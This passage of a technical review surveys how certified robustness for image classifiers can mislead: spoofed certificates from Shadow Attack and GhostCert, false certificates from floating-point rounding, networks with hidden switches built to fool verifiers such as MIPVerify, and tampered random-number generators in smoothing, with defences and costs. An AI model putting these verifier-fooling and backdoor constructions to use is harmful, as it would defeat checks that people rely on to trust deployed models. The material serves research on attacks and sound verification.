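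Cullen and colleagues use a related argument to justify publishing their attack. They argue that any security gained by ignoring new attacks is illusory. The same reasoning applies to a provider who hides the radii and assumes that no attacker can compute them.

Withholding radii also has a drawback, since users can no longer see how large a perturbation each prediction can withstand. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues observe that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, so many users may not know what to do with a radius anyway. A provider can replace some of the lost information by publishing certified accuracy over a test set, which lets outsiders compare models without giving an attacker the radius of any particular image.

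The provider can also use the radii internally, for instance by sending predictions with small radii to a person for review. This works only if adversarial images tend to have small radii, but *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* describes barely visible perturbations that produce large certified radii for the wrong label.

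## Valid certificates for wrong labels

Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, so they end close to the decision boundary, where certified radii are small. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that correctly classified inputs had much larger robustness radii than misclassified ones, including adversarial examples. It proposes using the radius to screen a deployed network's inputs. Cullen and colleagues likewise expected that a radius of zero would prompt a closer look at the input in a working system.

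An attacker who knows about the screening can push the input further past the boundary. In the linear example with w = (3, 4), the original input has a radius of 2. A perturbation of length 2.1 straight across the boundary changes the label but leaves the altered input with a radius of 0.1. A perturbation of length 4 gives it a radius of 2, the same as the original. These radii are exact, so a better verifier would not help.

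### Constancy and correctness

A certificate proves only that the predicted label stays the same near an input, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that labels every MNIST image "7" has a valid certificate of unlimited radius for each image, although it is wrong about 90% of the time.

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph correctly with a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate rules out adversarial examples within 0.5 of the photograph but not beyond, so an altered copy further away may get a wrong label and its own certificate. Both certificates are true because they cover separate regions. The literature calls the second one "spoofed", although the verifier produced it correctly and the attacker did not forge it.

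### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced an attack that aims for such certificates. Spoofing takes a perturbation larger than the certified radius, so their Shadow Attack sets no limit on distance. Instead, it tries to make a large perturbation hard to see. For a chosen wrong label, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

L(x + δ) + λ₁·C(δ) + λ₂·TV(δ) + λ₃·D(δ)

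Against a smoothed classifier, L measures how far the network is from giving the wrong label to all the noisy copies of the altered image. A low L therefore means a lopsided vote and a large certified radius. The other three terms are penalties, and the constants λ set their weights:

- C grows with the average change to each colour channel, which discourages extreme shifts in colour.
- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth perturbations.
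- D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ from one another. If it is zero, pixels only become lighter or darker.

A broad, soft shadow across the image scores well on all three even if its ℓ2 length is large. The attack runs once for each wrong label and keeps the best result. It found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version that changed all three colours by the same amount succeeded on 98.5% of them.

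The table compares the average certified radii of natural images and successful attack images.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

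On CIFAR-10, screening by radius would backfire. At σ = 0.5, rejecting every radius below 0.5 would exclude the average natural image and accept the average spoofed one. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack images had larger radii on average for the various models and noise levels, but in the last two rows the spoofed radii were almost 40% smaller. They tried only ten target labels per image on ImageNet to save computation, so a full search might have found larger spoofed radii.

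Training the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples did not remove the problem. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised the average natural radius from 0.47 to 0.60, but the average spoofed radius stayed at 0.65.

Spoofing does not depend on the small chance that a smoothing certificate is false. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines CROWN with interval arithmetic and gives deterministic ℓ∞ certificates. For these networks, L was the term that the training method uses to tighten the bounds, so the attack looked for images at which the verifier could prove that the wrong label was constant. The next table gives averages over groups of eight or nine networks.

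| ε and network size | Natural images with a certificate for the correct label | Attack images with a certificate for a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255, large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255, small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255, large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In every group, attacked images received certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received them for correct ones. (The paper's text gives a spoofing rate of roughly 15% for ε = 2/255, which does not agree with its table.) When the attack used the ordinary classification loss, its failure rate was about 50% higher, so most of these certificates came from optimizing for a certificate as well as a wrong label.

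### Spoofing with smaller perturbations

The Shadow Attack's perturbations are smooth but long. Vo, Haq and colleagues, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether spoofing needs perturbations of this size. Their attack, GhostCert, returns to an ordinary ℓ2 limit but changes only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier:

1. GradCAM, which uses gradients to locate the areas that influence a network's decision, produces a map of important pixels. For transformers, the attack uses attention maps instead.
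2. The Segment Anything Model divides the image into regions with natural boundaries, such as a dog's head.
3. The attack scores each region by its overlap with the map and keeps the best five.
4. PGD then alters only these regions. It averages its gradient over noisy copies, so that a large majority of them end up with the wrong label.

The attacker needs full access to the model and must know σ.

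Vo and colleagues attacked three smoothed defences for ImageNet: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks that averages their scores before the vote, and DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before a transformer classifies the image. They tested the first two at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and DensePure at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. For each setting, they used 100 images that the defence had labelled correctly and certified, and they limited the ℓ2 distance to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

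GhostCert succeeded on nearly all images against the ensemble at σ = 0.25 when any wrong label counted as a success, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. GhostCert's success rate against DensePure for any wrong label ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the distance limit and noise, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

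For the single network, the average spoofed radius approached or exceeded the average radius of the original images. The same was true of the ensemble at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1.0 all the attacks produced smaller radii than the originals had.

The success rates for "any wrong label" may overstate how often spoofing worked. The main paper describes them as the share of images the defence misclassified, but the extended version, *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2025), counts every image that the defence did not certify with its original label, which would include abstentions.

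The results for a chosen wrong label avoid this ambiguity, because an attack succeeds only if it obtains a certificate for that label. Against the single network at σ = 0.5, attacks led to abstentions on 84% of images with a distance limit of 2 and 45% with a limit of 10. At most 16% of images can therefore have received a spoofed certificate with the limit of 2. At σ = 0.25, the abstention rates for the same limits were 8% and 2%.

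A test on 20 images compared GhostCert, which targets important regions, with a version that altered a random half of the pixels. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.5 with a limit of 10, both succeeded on 90% of images when any wrong label would do. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on six images (30%) and the random version on one (5%). Targeting important regions therefore seems to help with the harder task, though the sample is tiny.

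### How far the altered images moved

An altered image with a spoofed certificate must lie at least r + r′ from the original, where r is the original's certified radius and r′ is the spoofed one. Vo and colleagues give the radii and distances for two example images, so readers can compare each attack with this minimum.

| Original radius | Attack | Spoofed radius | Minimum ℓ2 distance | Actual ℓ2 distance | Ratio |
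|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Shadow Attack | 1.14 | 1.54 | 13.28 | 8.6 |
| 0.40 | GhostCert | 1.23 | 1.63 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.58 | Shadow Attack | 1.23 | 1.81 | 12.94 | 7.1 |
| 0.58 | GhostCert | 1.23 | 1.81 | 6 | 3.3 |

GhostCert came much closer to the minimum, and may have less room for improvement than the ratios suggest. The defences sampled 1,000 noisy copies per image, which caps the certified radius at 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If the examples used that noise level, every noisy copy got the wrong label in three of the four cases, and the true radius around the altered image may be larger than 1.23. The original image's true radius may also exceed its certified radius. Either would raise the real minimum. But GhostCert as published rescales its perturbation to the full distance limit at each step. Vo and colleagues set those limits, 4 and 6, in advance, so a smaller perturbation might also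 have worked.

An ℓ2 distance of 4, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about 2.6 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, and a distance of 13.28 changes it by 8.7. But GhostCert concentrates its changes in chosen regions. If those regions covered a quarter of the image, the typical change within them at a distance of 4 would be 5.3 levels.

Vo and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At each distance limit, workers saw ten pairs of images, one made by GhostCert and the other by the Shadow Attack, and chose the more natural-looking image in each pair. One pair contained an obvious manipulation to identify workers who answered at random. Nearly 50 valid participants remained at the limits of 2 and 10. Workers chose the GhostCert image 74% of the time at a limit of 2, and between 58% and 69% of the time at the higher limits, compared with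 about 50% expected if the images looked equally natural. Because the study compares the attacks only with each other, it does not measure how often people would notice that an image had been altered.

### What certified accuracy guarantees

Neither attack refutes a certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues call a spoofed certificate's claim "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues accept that their attack leaves the certificates valid. In the two examples above, GhostCert's perturbation was about ten times the original image's certified radius, so it lay far outside the region that the defence had certified.

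The promise concerns attacks that start from correctly labelled inputs. Certified accuracy measures it as the share of inputs that have both a correct label and a certificate of radius r. Mangal and colleagues prove that accuracy under any attack limited to radius r cannot fall below this share.

The proof assumes that the true label does not change within r of a natural input, so a small perturbation cannot turn a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog. The proof concerns the full population of inputs, so results on a test set are only estimates. Mangal and colleagues point to standard statistical bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, to account for the gap between the two. For example, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, measured on 500 images. If those images are a random sample of the inputs the classifier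 will be used on, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 31.5% on its certified accuracy over the population, at 95% confidence.

This is a real security claim. It doesn't depend on a certificate for the altered image, so a spoofed certificate cannot weaken it. However, it is limited by how far the attacker may alter the image. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, even GhostCert's smallest distance limit, 2, exceeds any distance the defences could certify with 1,000 noisy copies, so they give no guarantee against changes that large, whether or not anyone has found a way to spoof them.

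### What the recipient of an input can conclude

Certified accuracy describes a classifier before deployment. Some systems would also compute a certificate for every input they receive and return a label only if the check succeeds. Mangal and colleagues prove a guarantee for these systems. Suppose an attacker can alter an image by at most ε, and the received image x′ has a certificate of radius ε. The original must lie within ε of x′, so the recipient can conclude, without seeing the original, that the classifier would have given it the same label.

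The conclusion "x is not an adversarial example" depends on the assumption that the attacker stayed within ε. Without that assumption, a certificate of radius r′ shows only that either the classifier would have given the original image the same label or the attacker moved the image by more than r′. Neither the certificate nor an exact value of r* at x′ can show which is true. GhostCert's images were moved by more than r′.

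The label can also be wrong in the first case, because the classifier may have mislabelled the original. Cohen and colleagues' classifier at σ = 0.5 labelled 57% of unaltered images correctly. When nobody is attacking, a large radius is still some evidence that the label is correct. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at inputs where they were locally robust. An attacker who spoofs certificates exploits this tendency.

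Cullen and colleagues base the argument of their 2025 position paper on this ambiguity. A certified radius may measure the distance from a clean image to an adversarial one, from an adversarial image back to a clean one, or between adversarial images with different wrong labels. They conclude that certificates provide "no information for distinguishing between clean and attacked samples", since both kinds of input can have one. They are right that a certificate cannot prove an input is clean, but "no information" goes too far, because attacks not designed to obtain a certificate often produce inputs with a small certified radius, which screening can catch.

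Screening also forces the attacker to move the image further, since the two certified balls cannot overlap. But a system that accepted only radii of at least 1.0 would reject many unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled only 37% of test images correctly with a radius of 1.0 or more, so it would have rejected or mislabelled the rest. An attacker can also cause rejections, as GhostCert's abstentions show, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use failed checks to make a model less useful.

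A further obstacle is that smoothing, according to Mangal and colleagues, is too slow for checking inputs as they arrive. They recommend certificates based on Lipschitz constants instead. These would give an answer sooner, but the answer would have the same two interpretations.

Some researchers now design certificates for inputs that may already contain an attack. *MRCert* (Chan, 2026) considers an attacker who can change only a small patch of an image. It classifies masked versions of the image and aims to prove that the returned label is correct even if the image already contained a patch when it arrived. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, it achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched images, while the best earlier method in the comparison failed completely. Such a proof addresses more directly whether the recipient has the right label, but it still depends on a limit on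 the patch's size.

### Whether users rely on certificates too much

A spoofed certificate does harm only if a person or another program trusts the label more because of it. Cullen and colleagues argue that this is likely, because the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more than certificates can provide, and they urge certification researchers to close this gap. If users then drop other protections, a system with certificates could be less secure than one without them.

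The wording of both papers on spoofing gives some support to this concern. They describe a certificate as a guarantee that the input is not an adversarial example, but mention only in some places that the guarantee is limited to a chosen distance. A reader who misses this limit would take the certificate as proof that nobody has tampered with the image.

A system can also rely too heavily on certificates by design. Mangal and colleagues suggest it could reject inputs without a certificate or flag them for a person to check. If people check only those inputs, no one will review an adversarial image with a spoofed certificate, even though a reviewer might have caught it. Reviewing a random sample of certified inputs as well would restore some of this protection.

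No one appears to have directly measured how much users over-rely on certificates. Cullen and colleagues instead draw a parallel with user studies of differential privacy, which mathematically limits what published data reveal about any one person. Participants in the GhostCert study were asked about the appearance of images, not about their trust in labels. Real cases may also be scarce, since Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that few practitioners had adopted certified defences. An experiment could show one group of operators only a classifier's labels and another group the same labels with certificates, then compare how often each group caught wrong labels.

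## Certificates that fail in deployed arithmetic

A spoofed certificate is true, but a certificate can also be false, meaning that the certified region contains an adversarial example. Apart from bugs, this usually happens because the proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers, while the attack targets the deployed network, which rounds almost every result.

### Rounding and the order of addition

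Computers store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in the common 32-bit format and about 16 in the 64-bit format. After each operation, the hardware rounds the result to a number it can store. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. A 64-bit computation from left to right gives 0, because 10^20 + 2020 rounds to 10^20. Computing 10^20 − 10^20 first gives 2020.

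A unit in a network may add up hundreds of products, and different libraries and chips add them in different orders, which can change the rounded result. *TAO* (2025) also lists fused operations and scheduling variations among the reasons deployed systems do not always reproduce the same result. One set of weights therefore defines many slightly different functions. Rounding can also change a function's basic properties. SoftSign, an activation function sometimes used instead of ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

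The verifier rounds too. Mixed-integer solvers generally work in floating point and accept constraints that hold within a small tolerance.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter only where the margin is also tiny. If the smallest margin in a region is 0.0000001 and rounding can shift it by 0.000001, the deployed network may change its label even though the proof is correct for real numbers. To exploit this, an attacker needs an input that is barely robust or a network with unusually large rounding errors.

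### Finding inputs at the edge

An exact verifier is a good tool for finding such inputs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, in three steps:

1. Darken a natural image until the verifier can only just prove it robust. A binary search looks for a brightness at which the proof succeeds but would fail if the image were darker by about one part in ten million.
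2. Use the verifier to find the input with almost the lowest margin in the certified region.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of this input and keep those that lower the margin computed by the deployed network. Stop after 1,000 rounds.

The smallest margin in the region varies continuously with brightness, so it must pass through zero somewhere between a robust image and a non-robust one, and near that point rounding determines the predicted label.

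They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, and one on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2/255. They then attacked 32 certified images from each dataset on five PyTorch implementations of convolution. The table gives the number of images for which they found an adversarial example inside the certified region.

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
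| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It succeeded most often against Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. Many attempts failed because the verifier timed out, which left the search too far from the boundary.

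Jia and Rinard left the trained weights unchanged but chose the starting images. An attacker who has to start from a given photograph will usually find it farther from the boundary between robust and non-robust inputs.

A looser verifier stops certifying before it reaches the edge. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, looseness does not reliably prevent false certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that bounds the slope of the margin, computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. He collected 30 false certificates for each of three ordinary image classifiers, at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. To certify a radius ε, the certifier requires the margin to exceed Lε, where L is the slope bound. This threshold shrinks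 with ε, but the rounding errors do not.

Murray searched for false certificates on unaltered test images at the radii normally used for these networks, such as 0.3 for MNIST, and found none. The search was not exhaustive, but it suggests that rounding rarely matters for ordinary 32-bit networks at useful radii. When the same networks ran in a 16-bit format, the radii of the false certificates grew to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

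Even the exact formula for linear classifiers can fail because of rounding errors. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searched systematically through these errors and found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models. It also found some inside a conservative radius from a prominent neural-network verifier.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can make rounding errors matter far from the edge. Zombori and colleagues designed a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and a unit that computes

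C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

where ω is a huge number such as 10^17. The earlier layers make B equal to 1 when x is at most 0.5 and smaller when x is above 0.5. C is therefore 1 in the lower half of the range, where the network returns one label, and 0 in almost all of the upper half, where it returns the other.

The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. A solver that adds it to 10^17 first loses it to rounding, so C appears to be 0 everywhere and the label never seems to change. Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether x = 0.75 had an adversarial example anywhere in the valid range. They tried 500 random settings for the slope of B and 17 values of ω, with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

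A weight of 10^17 is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. At ω = 2^54, the smallest value they tested, the weights in these layers average only about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. This version misled all three solvers in at least 92% of cases at that value and in every case at larger values.

They then used the design as a hidden switch in the small certifiable MNIST network, whose exact adversarial error at ε = 0.1 was 4.38%. When the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the switch moves every label up by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. This pixel is always 0 in MNIST, so the network behaves normally on the test set. An attacker can trigger the switch in any image with a change well within the limit of 0.1. The true adversarial error is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

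Ordinary attacks exposed this switch. PGD succeeded on more than 30% of images and another attack on more than 90%, while each succeeded on less than 3% against the original network. A more complicated trigger that used several pixels hid the switch from both attacks.

In preliminary tests of other verifiers, Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 images it processed, and nnenum wrongly certified 180 of 980. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, found the adversarial example in the simple network but could not process the convolutional one.

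Changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion defends against this attack and takes little computation. The two huge terms then no longer cancel. About half the time, the switch is permanently off. Otherwise it still works, but the verifier can detect it, as it did for 98.3% of test images in one experiment. The changes did not affect the original network's accuracy or its adversarial error. Zombori and colleagues suggest certifying and deploying the altered network, but they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

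Jia and Rinard built a network that defeats the verifier CROWN by exploiting a common shortcut. To save time, verifiers often merge layers whose units are always on into a single matrix, which produces different rounding errors from computing the layers separately. They set a later unit exactly at the point where it would switch on. CROWN proved that this unit stayed off, but Jia and Rinard found inputs that turned it on in all five PyTorch implementations they tested. Multiplying the scores by 10^7 would make the error as large as an ordinary difference between scores.

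Murray's attack works even if the verifier makes no rounding errors. He added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then cancelled the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic, this changes almost nothing, and the slope bounds stay the same. But a 32-bit floating-point number near a million is accurate only to the nearest sixteenth, so the cancellation leaves large errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those images, he found another image within that radius that got a different label. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

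| Network | Starting images | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered, usual radius | No false certificates found | Murray |
| Ordinary | Darkened to the edge of robustness | 82 false certificates in 320 cases | Jia and Rinard |
| Large constant added and cancelled | Unaltered, usual radius | 24, 204 and 370 false certificates found | Murray |
| Hidden switch | Unaltered, usual radius | Reported error 4.38%, true error 100% | Zombori and colleagues |

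Murray describes work by Szász and colleagues, who planted backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as its numerical precision or order of addition, rather than by the image. A sum like 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 could serve as a detector, since it comes to 1 in one order and 0 in another. A network could then pass both verification and ordinary testing on one machine but misbehave on another.

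### Rounded and tampered noise in smoothing

Randomized smoothing is also vulnerable to rounding, because its proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, and rounding can leave traces of the original image in those copies.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show this with a classifier of single numbers. Choose a = 210/255, or about 0.82, and return label 1 whenever the computer finds that

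(x − a) + a = x

In real arithmetic this always holds. In floating point it held for all 100,000 noisy copies of a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The majority vote therefore gives label 1 at a and label 0 at 0. Yet with σ = 0.5, the certificate at a covers a radius of 1.26, which includes the adversarial example at distance 0.82. Taking more samples would not help, because the error comes from floating-point arithmetic rather than sampling.

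The effect grows with the number of coordinates. For σ = 1 and most pixel values, Voráček and Hein could find another value at most 2/255 away that could have produced less than 99% of the first value's noisy results. If half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values are changed in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed image is below 0.99^1536, or about one in five million. The two images then share almost no noisy copies, although the proof assumes that their noise distributions overlap heavily.

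Voráček and Hein use this to construct a classifier with certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, even though every one of these images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier near known test images and an ordinary network everywhere else to pass an inspection. They also give a sound version of smoothing that assumes only a source of fair coin flips and adds almost no computation for ordinary digital images. On the classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those from standard smoothing, so they have no evidence that the problem affects normally trained networks.

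The noise can also come from a compromised source. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. NumPy generates Gaussian noise from random 64-bit integers, using 8 bits of each to select a range, one for the sign and the rest for the position within the range. One attack changes some negative signs to positive. Another alters the range bits so that more of the noise falls close to zero, which makes the votes agree more and the certified radius larger.

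Dahiya and colleagues tested 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25. When all the noise was positive, the certified radius more than doubled for 18% of the images on which the original and altered classifiers agreed. The largest increase was a factor of 81, but the original radius in that case was at most 0.01, because no certificate can exceed about 0.80 with 10,000 noisy copies. The subtlest version of the sign attack more than doubled the radius for 5% of images, by a factor of up to 18. They measured the inflated radii but inferred the danger from Cohen and colleagues' earlier attack results. A larger radius is not necessarily false, since the original one may have been loose.

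A defender can detect the tampering more easily with more data. NIST publishes 15 statistical tests for random number generators. With streams of a million bits, three of these tests caught every attack. The subtlest sign attack passed the frequency test in only 299 of 1,000 runs, when a good generator should pass at least 980. But the two subtlest attacks became detectable only with streams longer than 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits. A separate test of whether 5,000 samples looked Gaussian missed the subtlest version of the attack on the range bits. Running the full NIST suite takes hours, so a deployed system cannot repeat it continuously.

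### What sound arithmetic costs

The simplest remedy for rounding errors is a safety margin, such as verifying a network at ε = 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the errors, and that a malicious designer can make them much larger than usual.

Murray proves such a limit. His check requires

m(x) > Lε + E

where E bounds how far rounding can shift the margin at x and at every other input within ε. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. This check rejects every false certificate from his earlier experiments.

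Another method is outward rounding, which stores each number as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. With four digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334. The interval always contains the true value, but it widens with every operation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* proposes this method as a defence against its own attack. The verifier GPUPoly also uses such bounds.

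The table shows how much certified accuracy the two methods lose on 32-bit networks. Murray's "worst-case" E uses only the weights and the size of the input, while his "measured" E also uses a 64-bit run of the network.

| Dataset | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, worst-case E | Murray, measured E | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
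| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

The comparison isn't exact, because GPUPoly certifies an ℓ∞ region that fits inside Murray's ℓ2 ball. Part of GPUPoly's loss comes from running its own analysis in 32-bit arithmetic. When Murray moved that analysis to 64 bits and accounted for less of the network's rounding error, GPUPoly reached 17.49% on Fashion-MNIST and 3.00% on CIFAR-10. Both methods lost nothing on 64-bit networks but could not certify any images on 16-bit ones. Murray's check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after up to a few minutes of preparation per network.

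A designer can also remove the rounding errors from the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. Such a network needs special training, which researchers have studied much less than ordinary training. Solvers that compute with exact fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but they would probably be slow, and their proofs would still apply only to a network that also computes exactly.

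The most direct approach is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests general software verifiers on neural-network code, and notes that earlier attempts had mixed results. Murray reports that such tools still handle only small networks. A proof about one program may also fail when the library or the chip changes. Fixing the order of operations would help, but *TAO* notes that this makes programs slower and takes considerable engineering work.

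Most verifiers have adopted none of these remedies. Murray writes that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several other leading tools assume real arithmetic for the network and for their own calculations.

### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

To check a counterexample, we measure its distance from the original input and run the deployed network on both. If the distance is within the certified radius and the label changes, the certificate is false for that implementation. Otherwise, we discard the counterexample. This check is valid even if the program that found the counterexample had bugs or rounded badly. The organisers of the verification competition settle disagreements this way.

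Rounding errors do not accumulate in the ℓ∞ distance, which needs only one subtraction per pixel, but they can in the ℓ2 distance, which involves a long sum and a square root. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* therefore distinguishes attacks whose computed distance is below the certified radius from those whose true distance is below it. Some attacks met the stricter true-distance condition, though fewer than met the computed one.

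We have to confirm a certificate by checking the verifier's reasoning, because the region it covers contains too many images to run the network on each one. With 8-bit pixels and ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can take at least 26 values, so the region contains more than 10^1,100 images.

A checker for branch-and-bound proofs must confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the bound in each case follows from the constraints. It can do this with exact fractions, without knowing how the solver chose the cases. The checker can be much simpler than the solver, though the proof may be extremely long. Marabou already produces proofs of this kind for some queries.

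A checker that uses exact arithmetic would expose the trick in Zombori and colleagues' network, because it would not round away the 1 when adding it to 10^17. It would still accept the certificates for Murray's altered networks, which are correct in real arithmetic. A verifier can catch those failures only if the statement it proves accounts for the deployed network's rounding.

Murray proved his method correct in Rocq, a proof checker. He wrote the proofs with AI tools, including Claude Code, but readers do not have to trust those tools because Rocq checks each step. Someone still has to confirm that the definitions describe the real network and that the assumptions are true. For the experiments, he used a separate Python certifier of about 2,000 lines, which has not been proved correct. He checked part of it against the output of the earlier verified certifier, and leaves generating the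 program directly from the proofs to future work.
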